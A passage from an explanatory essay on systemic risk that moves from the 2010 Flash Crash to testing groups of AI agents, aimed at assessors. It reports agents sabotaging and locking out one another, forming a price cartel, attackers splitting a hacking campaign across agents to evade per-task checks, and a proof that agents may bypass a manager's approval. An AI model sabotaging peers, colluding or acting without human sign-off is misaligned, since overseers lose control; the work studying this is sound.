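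The mutual fund company Waddell & Reed did this on 6 May. Traders were already nervous about economic news from Europe. By mid-afternoon, as CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) noted in *Crash Cart*, sellers were struggling to find buyers.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:41 | High-frequency traders and other buyers absorb the first sales |
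| 2:41–2:45 | The price falls steeply. By 2:45 the program has sold about 35,000 contracts |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
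| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The fund company had set the program to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Tying sales to volume is normally a sensible way to avoid flooding a market, because high volume usually means plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, avoid holding large positions. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they began reselling, often to each other. Each resale added to the volume, so the program sold faster even though few new buyers had appeared.

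As in the booksellers' case, this loop could sustain itself only if its multiplier were above one. If each contract the program sells changes hands v times in the next minute, the program responds by selling another 0.09 × v contracts, so the multiplier is above one only if v is above about 11. In a calm market the effect dies out. The burst at 2:45 shows that high-frequency traders could pass contracts around very quickly, but it doesn't give v for the program's own contracts.

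The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares or funds. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which removed buyers. Some of the remaining offers were placeholders at prices nobody had expected to trade at, such as one cent a share. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent and returned to $39.51 within four minutes (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

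### How much the sell order explains

In another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every account's E-mini trades on 6 May and the three days before. The high-frequency traders and other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, so the fund company was trying to sell more than twelve times what they were willing to hold.

They also found that the high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same statistical relationship to price changes during the crash as on the previous days. This is strong evidence that the harm came from many traders' combined actions. Someone who had inspected one of the high-frequency trading programs on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as it showed during the crash the next day.

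Aldrich and colleagues used records of all orders, including those that never led to a trade. They agree with the regulators that the sell order and the day's unsettled conditions together are enough to explain the crash. They are more doubtful about the role of Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* quotes the CFTC's allegation that he "directly contributed" to the crash, but Aldrich and colleagues found that orders like his, far from the current price, had almost no effect on later prices.

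Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Public reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had begun to arrive late when the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the trades as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust their data and returned once they knew which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary.

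Menkveld and Yueshen, in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, put more weight on a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices aligned across markets. Without that trading, the fund company could sell only to E-mini buyers, while buyers of the nearly equivalent fund were paying over 1% more. They describe their evidence as suggestive. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and says the true cause of the crash is still not understood.

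Analysts even disagree about what the program did. The data company Nanex argued that none of its orders were placed to execute immediately, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were. The sell order probably contributed a great deal to the crash, but nobody has shown that it would have caused one on a calmer day.

### An assessment of the selling program

If the fund company had written an impact assessment of the program in April 2010, it would have listed the purpose as protecting investors' savings and the main risk as selling at a poor price. The assessor might have tested the program by replaying an ordinary day's trading. If 3 million E-minis changed hands evenly over the 405 minutes of the main session, the program would sell about 670 a minute and finish in just under two hours. The assessor would have recorded that the program kept to 9% of trading volume, as intended.

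On 6 May the program sold about 2,700 contracts a minute between 2:32 and 2:45, four times as many, and it also kept to 9%. The company's past experience would have been reassuring too. According to the joint report, it had made a sale of at least this size within the previous year, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. But for that earlier sale it had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time as well as volume.

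The assessment's scope would have been too narrow, because the program cannot affect the market's volume in a replay. The assessor could have corrected this by asking what would happen if the program's own sales raised the volume, but the answer would have depended on other firms' programs, which are trade secrets. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers still could not recreate the crash almost six years later, partly because they did not have those programs' specifications.

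The general danger was easier to predict. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 theoretical paper by Huang and Wang, in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the intermediaries and causes a crash without any bad news. An assessor who knew this work could have warned that a fast sale might cause a crash, but could not have predicted the day or how far prices would fall.

The fund company also had some control over the outcome, because it could have set the program to pause if the price fell by 2% within a few minutes, or never to sell more than 1,000 contracts a minute. Unlike the petrol stations, it had good reason to do so, since the crash cost it money. Such a limit would have reduced the program's contribution to the crash but would not have protected the market from other large sellers.

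Limits on buyers' programs can worsen a crash. A firm that stops buying when prices move abnormally protects itself, and its assessor would be right to count this as a safeguard. But when many firms stopped buying at once on 6 May, sellers had almost no buyers left. Each firm's assessor could have approved the safeguard without seeing the combined effect.

### Circuit breakers

An existing Chicago Mercantile Exchange safeguard triggered the pause at 2:45:28. It stops trading when the orders waiting to execute would push the price beyond a set range, which for the E-mini was 6 index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, traders can enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. An auction then sets a new starting price.

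Stock exchanges had no comparable pause for individual shares. In June 2010 the SEC approved five-minute pauses for shares in the S&P 500 that moved by 10% within five minutes. A system called limit up–limit down began replacing them in 2013. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The SEC also approved a ban on placeholder offers far from the market price.

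The old market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index and did not trigger on 6 May. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has normally stopped all US share trading for 15 minutes. This rule would have stopped trading during the 2010 crash. A 13% fall stops trading again, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

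All these measures act at the trading venue. An exchange can see orders arriving and halt trading for everyone at once, without knowing why each program is selling. The SEC also requires brokers to check the size and price of customers' orders before passing them on, but each broker checks only its own customers' orders, which would not reveal how other firms were about to react.

Circuit breakers can also interact. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual securities paused trading nearly 1,300 times. When trading in a share stopped, funds that held it became harder to value, so some traders stopped dealing in the funds too. Madhavan (2012), in *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash*, had expected the reforms to help but had not ruled out another crash with a different trigger.

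### Six ways a group of agents can fail

In a company that runs a chain of AI agents, the same organisation can be the seller, the buyers and the exchange. The Australian research organisation Gradient Institute wrote guidance for this situation with government support. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that one organisation controls every agent, and describe six failure modes with an invented example of each:

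| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on another agent's error | A forecasting agent misreads a chart, and other agents order materials and lorries to match |
| Communication failure | Agents lose or misread information | One agent calls a fragile substation "stable", and another tells residents to use power normally |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models fail on the same inputs | Five fraud-checking agents all miss the same new scheme |
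| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce a mistaken view | A marketing panel adopts its most forceful member's plan |
| Deficient theory of mind | Agents misjudge what others know or will do | One agent orders stock for a surge in demand while another raises prices and ends the surge |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue conflicting targets | One agent splits orders into $9,999 purchases to avoid another's $10,000 approval rule |

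The examples show how each failure could happen but don't measure how often it does. Cascading reliability failure and monoculture collapse are the easiest to quantify, and both can make a system look much safer than it is.

### Errors along a chain

A cascading reliability failure starts with an ordinary mistake. Reid and colleagues give several reasons why language-model agents make unexpected mistakes. An agent may do a hard task very well and an easier one poorly, or react badly to a small change in wording. It may lose track of its instructions during a long task, or respond differently to the same input because the model generates text partly at random.

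In one example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent analyses market trends well but reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K". The procurement agent places rush orders for enough materials to make 105,000 units. The production agent sees the high forecast and the large incoming delivery, so it moves workers from other products and books overtime. The logistics agent then reserves lorries and warehouses. By the time a manager notices the error, the company has committed millions.

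The misread chart is a fault in the forecasting agent, and a good test of that agent could reveal it. The rest of the failure comes from how the agents interact. Someone testing the procurement agent alone would give it a forecast and check that the order matched, and it would pass with 105,000 as easily as with 10,500. A human buyer might have asked why sales were about to increase tenfold, but the agents accept each other's output without such a check.

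Even small error rates add up along a chain. Suppose a task has n steps, each step is correct with probability r, the errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chain is then correct with probability:

R = r<sup>n</sup>

A chain of ten agents that are each 99% reliable is about 90% reliable (0.99<sup>10</sup>), and a chain of fifty is about 61% reliable. An organisation that required 99% reliability from each agent could approve all ten and still get about one wrong result in ten. For the ten-agent chain to be 99% reliable, each agent would have to be 99.9% reliable. Checking after each step, and catching and correcting nine out of ten errors, would have the same effect and might be easier than cutting the agents' error rate tenfold.

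A chain can be more reliable than the formula implies, because later agents sometimes correct earlier errors and because the agents may all fail on the same difficult cases. If ten agents all got the same 1% of cases wrong, the chain would still be right 99% of the time.

### Checkers with the same blind spot

Agents that check each other's work give much less protection against errors if they fail on the same cases. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, the probability that all three miss a given error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they always miss the same errors, the second and third checkers add nothing, and 10% of errors still get through.

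Real checkers probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of cases in which the three act as one, and suppose they are independent in the rest. The share of errors that all three miss is:

0.1c + 0.001(1 − c)

| Cases in which they act as one | Errors each misses alone | Errors all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 10% | about 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

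A small amount of shared failure removes most of the benefit of using several checkers. If the checkers succeed or fail together in a tenth of cases, they miss about eleven times as many errors as independent checkers would. Testing each checker separately cannot reveal this, because each one misses 10% of errors in every row of the table.

Reid and colleagues call this kind of correlated failure monoculture collapse. In their fraud example, five agents have different jobs, such as monitoring transactions and scoring risk, but all are versions of one base model. Fraudsters find phrasing that the model consistently misreads. All five agents judge the transactions legitimate, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Conformity bias can produce the same false agreement, but it requires the agents to influence each other, whereas these five would fail even if they never communicated.

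Using different models helps, but perhaps less than a buyer would hope, because developers train many of them on overlapping data with similar methods. Measuring how much it helps requires giving all the checkers the same cases. If each checker misses 10% of 1,000 known errors, three independent checkers would all miss about one of the same errors, while three that always failed alike would all miss about 100. This test is cheap, but a buyer can learn little from it about how the checkers would handle a fraud scheme that nobody has invented yet.

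### How arrangement affects errors

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with groups in 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. They kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. From records of the agents' work, they estimated how much extra work coordination failures caused, with a single agent counting as 1:

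| Arrangement | How the agents work | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each works alone, and a program joins the results without checking them | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | All exchange messages and try to agree | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs them, but they also talk to each other | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and reviews the results | 4.4 |

Overall, groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average, compared with 53% for single agents, so the top figure does not mean that they got 17 times as many tasks wrong.

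The results also varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, where agents could research separate questions, a centralised group succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, independent agents succeeded 17% of the time, compared with 57% for a single agent. An assessor therefore cannot apply the study's averages to a benefits system. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also no longer the latest, and newer ones may coordinate better.

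Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured something closer to a cascade. They introduced one false claim into a group of agents and measured the share that ended up stating it or relying on it. This was 100% in centralised groups, 98% in decentralised ones, 92% in layered groups, where each layer passes its work to the next, and 82% in layered groups whose members could also communicate within a layer.

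Centralised groups did best in one study and worst in the other, probably because a coordinator can stop a worker's mistake by reviewing it, but passes any false claim it accepts to everyone. An assessor should therefore test a centralised system with errors that start in the coordinator and errors that start elsewhere.

### When one organisation runs the chain

The benefits office could assess much of this in the three-agent version of the eligibility system, which turns payslips into draft decisions, because all three agents are inside the system boundary and the office can read every message between them.

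Before launch, the office could add deliberate errors to 500 old applications, such as entering a monthly wage of €1,050 as €10,500, and run them through the chain. It would count how many errors reached a decision letter and identify which agents could have caught them. If most got through, it could add a rule that sends any wage more than three times last year's to a caseworker. It could then repeat the test, and do so again whenever a supplier updated a model. The fund company could do nothing comparable in 2010 because it could not run other firms' programs or tell their owners to change them.

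The office would still miss some failures, because no set of trials covers every combination of the agents' actions. A supplier might decline to say which base model its agent uses, or change it without notice. But the office can use the contract to require suppliers to disclose the model and any changes to it, and can keep requiring a caseworker to approve refusals until it has enough results from real use.

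The office has less control once the fraud agency's flags enter the chain. If the eligibility agent and the fraud agent use the same base model, both may misread the same unusual but truthful application. The office might then treat the flag and its own agent's doubtful assessment as two separate reasons to refuse. To check whether they are separate, it could ask the fraud agency which base model its detector uses, which is much less sensitive than asking how the detector identifies fraud. It could also take applications that caseworkers had confirmed as truthful and count how often both agents had objected. If each agent wrongly objected to 10% of them, independent agents would both object to about 1%, while a figure near 10% would mean that the second objection added almost no evidence.

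## Simulations of groups of AI agents

The benefits office can test its chain of agents on old applications, but these don't change in response to its decisions. To see how agents react to one another over several months, an assessor can run them together in a simulation, where real agents act in an artificial environment. Reid and colleagues call simulation the workhorse of testing before launch. An agent's behaviour depends on its history, including earlier messages from other agents, and there are too many possible histories to write a test for each.

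### Building a simulation

A simulation needs an environment that responds to the agents, the agents themselves, the channels that connect them, and the controls that limit them. The benefits office might build one like this:

| Part | The benefits office's version |
|---|---|
| Environment | 2,000 invented applicants a month, most of them truthful |
| Agents | The eligibility agent, the fraud agent, and applicants' assistants that learn from results |
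| Channels | The web form, the fraud flags, and the refusals that go back to the fraud agency |
| Controls | A caseworker's review of some refusals |

Each round represents a month and ends with the fraud agent retraining on the refusals. The assessor invented the applicants, so they know who qualifies and can count wrongful refusals exactly.

After twelve rounds, the assessor reruns the simulation with one thing changed. If wrongful refusals rise when the assistants learn from results but not when their wording stays fixed, the learning is part of the cause. If the rise stops when the fraud agent trains only on confirmed fraud, the assessor has also found a remedy.

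The assessor should also vary the number of agents, since some problems begin only above a certain number, and introduce breakdowns such as lost messages or a malfunctioning agent. The agents' instructions should be reworded too, without changing their meaning. Reid and colleagues warn that a new wording or an extra tool effectively creates a different agent, so a result that depends on one exact wording is fragile. Because agents act partly at random, the assessor has to run every version of the simulation many times.

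The main evidence is the record of what the agents did and wrote to each other. An agent's explanation of an action is weaker evidence, because it may not match the process that produced the action. Another language model can read the records much faster than people, but the assessor should first compare its judgements with people's on a sample of them.

The results also need to be compared with a baseline, such as agents working separately. In one of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, while agents working separately found 21. But the group used about four times as much text, and about half of the flaws it found were in code outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Within those areas, the two methods used about the same amount of text per flaw.

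### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic ran most of its other experiments to look for failures, including the pricing game in which the agents formed a cartel. The agents were copies of the company's Claude models, and they often acted alike even when they had a huge range of options. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same moment, 18 each created a separate working copy of the code and named it "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though the agents could talk to each other.

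A test of one agent would not have revealed a problem, because "mvp-game-loop" is a sensible name that causes trouble only when 18 agents choose it. Copies of one model, such as the fraud-checking agents, can likewise all make the same poor decision.

In the most extreme example, several agents had to get jobs through a queue for a system with limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate. Each wrote a program that repeatedly requested a place, up to 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Ten agents each sending 30 requests a second would reach that total in a little over two hours. An agent alone on the system could have used the same program without crowding anyone out.

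A limit on each agent's requests would probably have prevented this, just as a price cap would have stopped the booksellers' loop. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

The game-building experiment also shows that a single measure can give a misleading picture of cooperation. Anthropic ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for twelve hours each and measured the share of their proposed changes that ended up in the finished code. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the groups grew, so a trial with ten agents would have been a poor guide to eighty. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did much better, but a second measure, of how much the agents worked on the same files, showed that they had avoided conflict mainly by leaving each other's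 work alone. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes into the finished code.

### Private facts and conflicting goals

Groups can also make worse decisions than their members would. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

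A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. An assessor who had tested only a single agent with all the facts would have approved all these models for the task.

Telling the agents to give more weight to a lone dissenter might help, but it could also make them easier to deceive. In a related experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. An assessor needs to run both tests, because a change that improves one score may lower the other.

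In one Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different programming language. They worked on a shared machine for up to four hours, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each instruction was harmless, but only one could be carried out. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use and ran it 120 times per model.

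With every model, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged it, disguised what they were doing and sometimes locked each other out of the machine. Even so, 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent winning by force or never settled.

The 98% figure is encouraging, but it describes only how the runs ended. In some of them, a Mythos agent first shut the others out and restored their access later. On a live system, such a lockout could do real damage. A truce can also leave the people who gave the instructions without what they asked for. In several runs the agents held a contest over which language performed best, and the losers abandoned their tasks. One agent looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour its own language. An assessor should therefore record what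 happened during each run, including whether anyone asked a person to settle the conflict.

### A simulated market

Anthropic's agents mostly dealt with copies of themselves in the same role. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market with two kinds of agent. Assistants bought meals or building work on behalf of customers, and other agents sold them on behalf of businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

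They measured a customer's benefit as:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't, and value is twice the usual price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a dish that usually costs $11, at a restaurant with live music. Buying it for $10 gives a benefit of $12 (22 − 10) if the restaurant has live music and a loss of $10 if it doesn't.

When the assistants saw only the three best matches, some models came close to the highest possible total benefit. With ordinary search, longer lists of results made customers worse off. Increasing the list from three results to a hundred reduced the total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

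One likely reason is that assistants tended to take the first offer they received. They chose it 60–100% of the time. Bansal and colleagues report that first offers had a 10 to 30 times advantage over later ones, although the advantage was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. With more businesses to contact, the first to reply was more likely to be a poor match.

A test that gives one agent a complete list of offers cannot reveal this bias toward the first offer, because no offer arrives first. When the researchers changed only the order of identical businesses in the search results, the leading models chose each position about equally often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the hardest model to manipulate with tricks such as fake awards. An assessor could have approved it on both tests, even though it accepted the first offer every time in some conditions.

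Now that the bias is known, anyone can test for it with one assistant and a few scripted sellers that reply at different times. Simulation is useful partly because it leads to simpler tests that nobody had thought of. The effect on the market is less certain. Bansal and colleagues expect businesses to compete on speed instead of price or quality, but their agents did not learn from past sales, so the simulated businesses could not adapt in this way. The models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait.

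### Whether safe agents make a safe group

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026), an essay by Bariach with Harry Law, argues that well-behaved agents do not necessarily form a well-behaved collective, although safer agents make a safe one more likely. Anderson gives the example of hackers who split a campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents, so that checks on each task missed the purpose of the whole. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in 2026 OpenAI agents coordinated with one another unprompted during an evaluation and took part in a real cyberattack.

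*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves mathematically that agents can be corrigible, or willing to accept correction or shutdown, individually but not as a group.

In their example, a firm is considering two advertising campaigns, each with its own agent. An agent can launch its campaign without asking, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap it. The manager knows how much profit each campaign would really make, but sometimes chooses wrongly. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so the profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, but is very unsure of both figures. The first agent's expected profits are:

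| First agent's choice | Second campaign scrapped | Second agent waits | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without asking | 0.48 | **0.41** | **−0.10** |
| Wait for the manager | **0.49** | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap the campaign | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

If only the first campaign is possible, the first agent waits, because the manager's knowledge is worth slightly more than the risk of a wrong decision. The second agent also waits if only its own campaign is possible, so each agent appears corrigible when assessed alone. When both campaigns are possible, the first agent does better by launching, whether the second waits or launches. The second agent then expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The only stable outcome is that both agents bypass the manager. An agent that waits would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects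 to lose money.

Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the profit from running both campaigns is the sum of their separate profits, any number of individually corrigible agents are also corrigible as a group. The same condition lets an assessor study each agent's harm separately and add up the results.

Even a small interaction between two campaigns can lead an agent to launch without asking its manager. With the same uncertainty and the same manager, an agent waits as long as it expects its campaign to add between −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects to add 0.40 waits. If running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, that agent expects to add 0.55 once the other campaign is running, and it launches without asking.

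The proof covers two agents and one human. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and have fixed beliefs that each knows the other holds. Communication might let them agree to wait, or let one mislead the other. Language models don't normally choose by calculating expected profits. The margins in the example are also small. The result shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is. Agrawal and colleagues did, however, find it with many other ways of combining the profits.

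An earlier version of *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* describes two countries' agents that detect a cyber threat and can each act or wait for human approval. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both agents wait and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each agent therefore does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. A simulation could look safe for a long time because both agents keep waiting, even though a single false alarm might push them both into acting. To test for this, the assessor would have to force one agent to act and see how the other responded, as Calvano and colleagues did when they forced a price cut.

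Developers publish little that would help an assessor with such questions. In August 2026, Anderson looked at system cards, the reports that companies release with new models, and the only multi-agent evaluations in them were the vending-machine contest and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

### Whether the results carry over

A test is valid to the degree that it measures what it claims to and its results hold in real use. The simulations described here share several weaknesses, the most obvious being that they use identical models. Anthropic expects real-world agents to act less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude.

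The mix of models can greatly affect a simulation's results. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, ran 214 simulations of a social network whose members used two, three or four different models. They gave the same personas to different models in turn to separate the model's effect from the persona's. With two models in the network, an agent's model accounted for 10.2% of the variation in how many comments its posts received. With four models, this rose to 31.7%, while the persona accounted for only 5.6%. A simulation with one model could not have shown this effect. The models were fairly small, and comment counts don't measure harm, but the study gives good reason to doubt results from simulations that use only copies of one model.

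In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) found something similar over a longer period. They ran five simulated towns for 15 days with the same roles and rules. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. Some towns governed themselves stably, while in another the whole population died out. Agents running the same model also behaved differently in the mixed town than in a town where every agent ran that model. But the researchers ran each town only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

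An assessor can include different models in a simulation, but not ones that don't exist yet, such as next year's writing assistants. Agents that learn create a similar problem, because a short simulation may end before they have adapted to each other. The businesses in Microsoft's simulated market were fixed, so they could not adapt.

Artificial settings can make failures look more or less likely than they are in practice. Anthropic gave its three quarrelling agents extensive control over the shared machine, which a careful company might not do. But simulations often give agents tidy information and only a few actions, so the agents never face the confusing choices that cause mistakes in real use. More detail can help, but the assessor has to match each added detail to the real system.

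Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to compensate. If 2% of the simulated runs fail and the assessor chooses a factor of 5, the assessment should assume a failure rate of 10%. The factor is a judgement about how realistic the simulation is, so it can easily be wrong. If no runs fail, the result is zero whatever the factor, so the assessor should instead multiply the highest failure rate consistent with the runs.

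### The cost of ruling out failure

That rate depends on the number of runs. If a group fails with probability p in each run, the probability that N independent runs all succeed is:

(1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, this has to be no more than 5% when p is 0.001. That takes 2,995 runs without a single failure, or about 3,000. Smaller numbers of runs rule out much less:

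| Runs without a failure | Failure rate ruled out | Work with this many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 95% | Akkil and colleagues, for each town |
| 5 | Above 45% | Bansal and colleagues, for each experiment |
| 120 | Above 2.5% | Anthropic's conflict experiment, for each model |
| 400 | Above 0.7% | Anthropic's test of private facts, for each model |
| 2,995 | Above 0.1% | None of these |

These studies were designed to find failures and did, so their small size is not a flaw. But a company that repeated one of them and saw no failures could conclude little about rare failures.

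The number of possible groups makes the problem far worse. Suppose ten agent designs might meet in the benefits system: the two agencies' agents and eight assistants. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. Excluding the empty group and the ten single agents leaves 1,013 groups. Testing each group 2,995 times would take about 3 million runs.

If each run covers twelve months at 2,000 applications a month, and each application costs 2 cents to process, a run costs €480. Testing one group to this standard would cost about €1.4 million, and testing all of them would cost about €1.5 billion. Even then, if every group failed on average once in 1,000 runs, about 50 of the 1,013 would pass by chance. The count of 1,013 also excludes groups that differ only in how many copies of each agent are present.

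Common failures take far fewer runs to find. If a group fails in half of its runs, five runs have a 97% chance of revealing the problem. The benefits office's loop would probably appear in most runs that included learning assistants, because it results from how the agents normally work. For this kind of failure, the effort needed to test every group is a weak reason to test none.

### Testing in stages

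The office can also limit its simulations to groups that include both agencies' agents and at least one assistant, which reduces the number of groups from 1,013 to 255. If three assistants account for most applicants, limiting the tests to those three leaves seven groups. The office could start with the group that contains all three, in realistic proportions. Fifty runs would cost €24,000 and would very probably reveal any failure that occurs in at least 6% of runs.

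To study a rare failure, the assessor can create the conditions that might cause it instead of repeating normal conditions thousands of times. For example, the assessor can make all the assistants adopt the same wording in the first month. This shows what would happen if those conditions arose, but not how likely they are.

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages: simple simulations, realistic tests in isolation, a small pilot with extra supervision, and full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes people to slightly more risk and checks the results of the one before. If the stages give different results, the organisation should find out why before it continues. They also recommend combining evidence from sources such as simulations, records from real use, comparisons with human teams and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. These methods have different weaknesses, so agreement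 between them is more convincing than many more runs of the same simulation.

A pilot can hide the failure it is meant to catch. If caseworkers check every refusal during the benefits office's pilot, they will correct most of the wrongful ones before the fraud agency can train its agent on them, and the loop will not start. A pilot in one town may also produce too few similar applications to trigger many flags. The office should therefore record what the eligibility agent would have decided without the caseworkers, and feed those decisions to a test copy of the fraud agent.

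The office could subscribe to popular assistants, as any applicant can, but it could not reproduce how suppliers improve them across thousands of customers. It would have to build a stand-in that revised its wording after each round. The fraud agency could run its own detector and return only the flags, to keep the detector's workings secret. With these substitutes, the simulation could show that the loop was plausible and which change would weaken it, but not how much wrongful refusals would rise. The office would still learn much more than it would have from the assessment forms, and it could take the results to the fraud agency.

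## Hazard analysis of a system of agents

A simulation of the benefits office would show the loop only if somebody had thought to include assistants that learn from results. Engineers who design aircraft and power stations also face the problem of knowing what to look for, and they use hazard analysis to search for dangers systematically. It requires a diagram of the system, a fixed set of questions and people who know how the system works.

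### Listing failures part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from the 1940s. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, analysts using it list what each part of a system should do and how it could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likely frequency and difficulty of detection. They then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and usually deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

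Suppose the fraud agent could attach a flag to the wrong applicant. With a severity of 8, an occurrence of 2 and a detection score of 5, the risk priority number is 80 out of a possible 1,000, and the office might add a check on reference numbers. The feedback loop is harder to list because the fraud agent does its job correctly throughout, flagging applications that resemble known group fraud. An analyst could count "flags a truthful application" as a failure, but would score its occurrence from the launch figure of 1 in 1,000, and the method would not connect that score to the applicants' assistants.

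Accidents can happen even when every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The device disabled cars while they were being carried on ferries, and they blocked the ferries until tow trucks could remove them. An FMEA of the ferry would have covered its engines and ramps, and an FMEA of the car would have confirmed that the device worked, so neither would have identified the hazard.

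NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed for a similar reason. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the ground, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Leveson and Thomas object to the assumption that analysts can study parts separately and then combine the results. That method works if the parts behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact only in ways that analysts can examine in pairs. The benefits office's agents meet none of these conditions. FMEA is still a sensible way to look for ordinary faults, such as an agent that misreads payslips.

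### Safety as control

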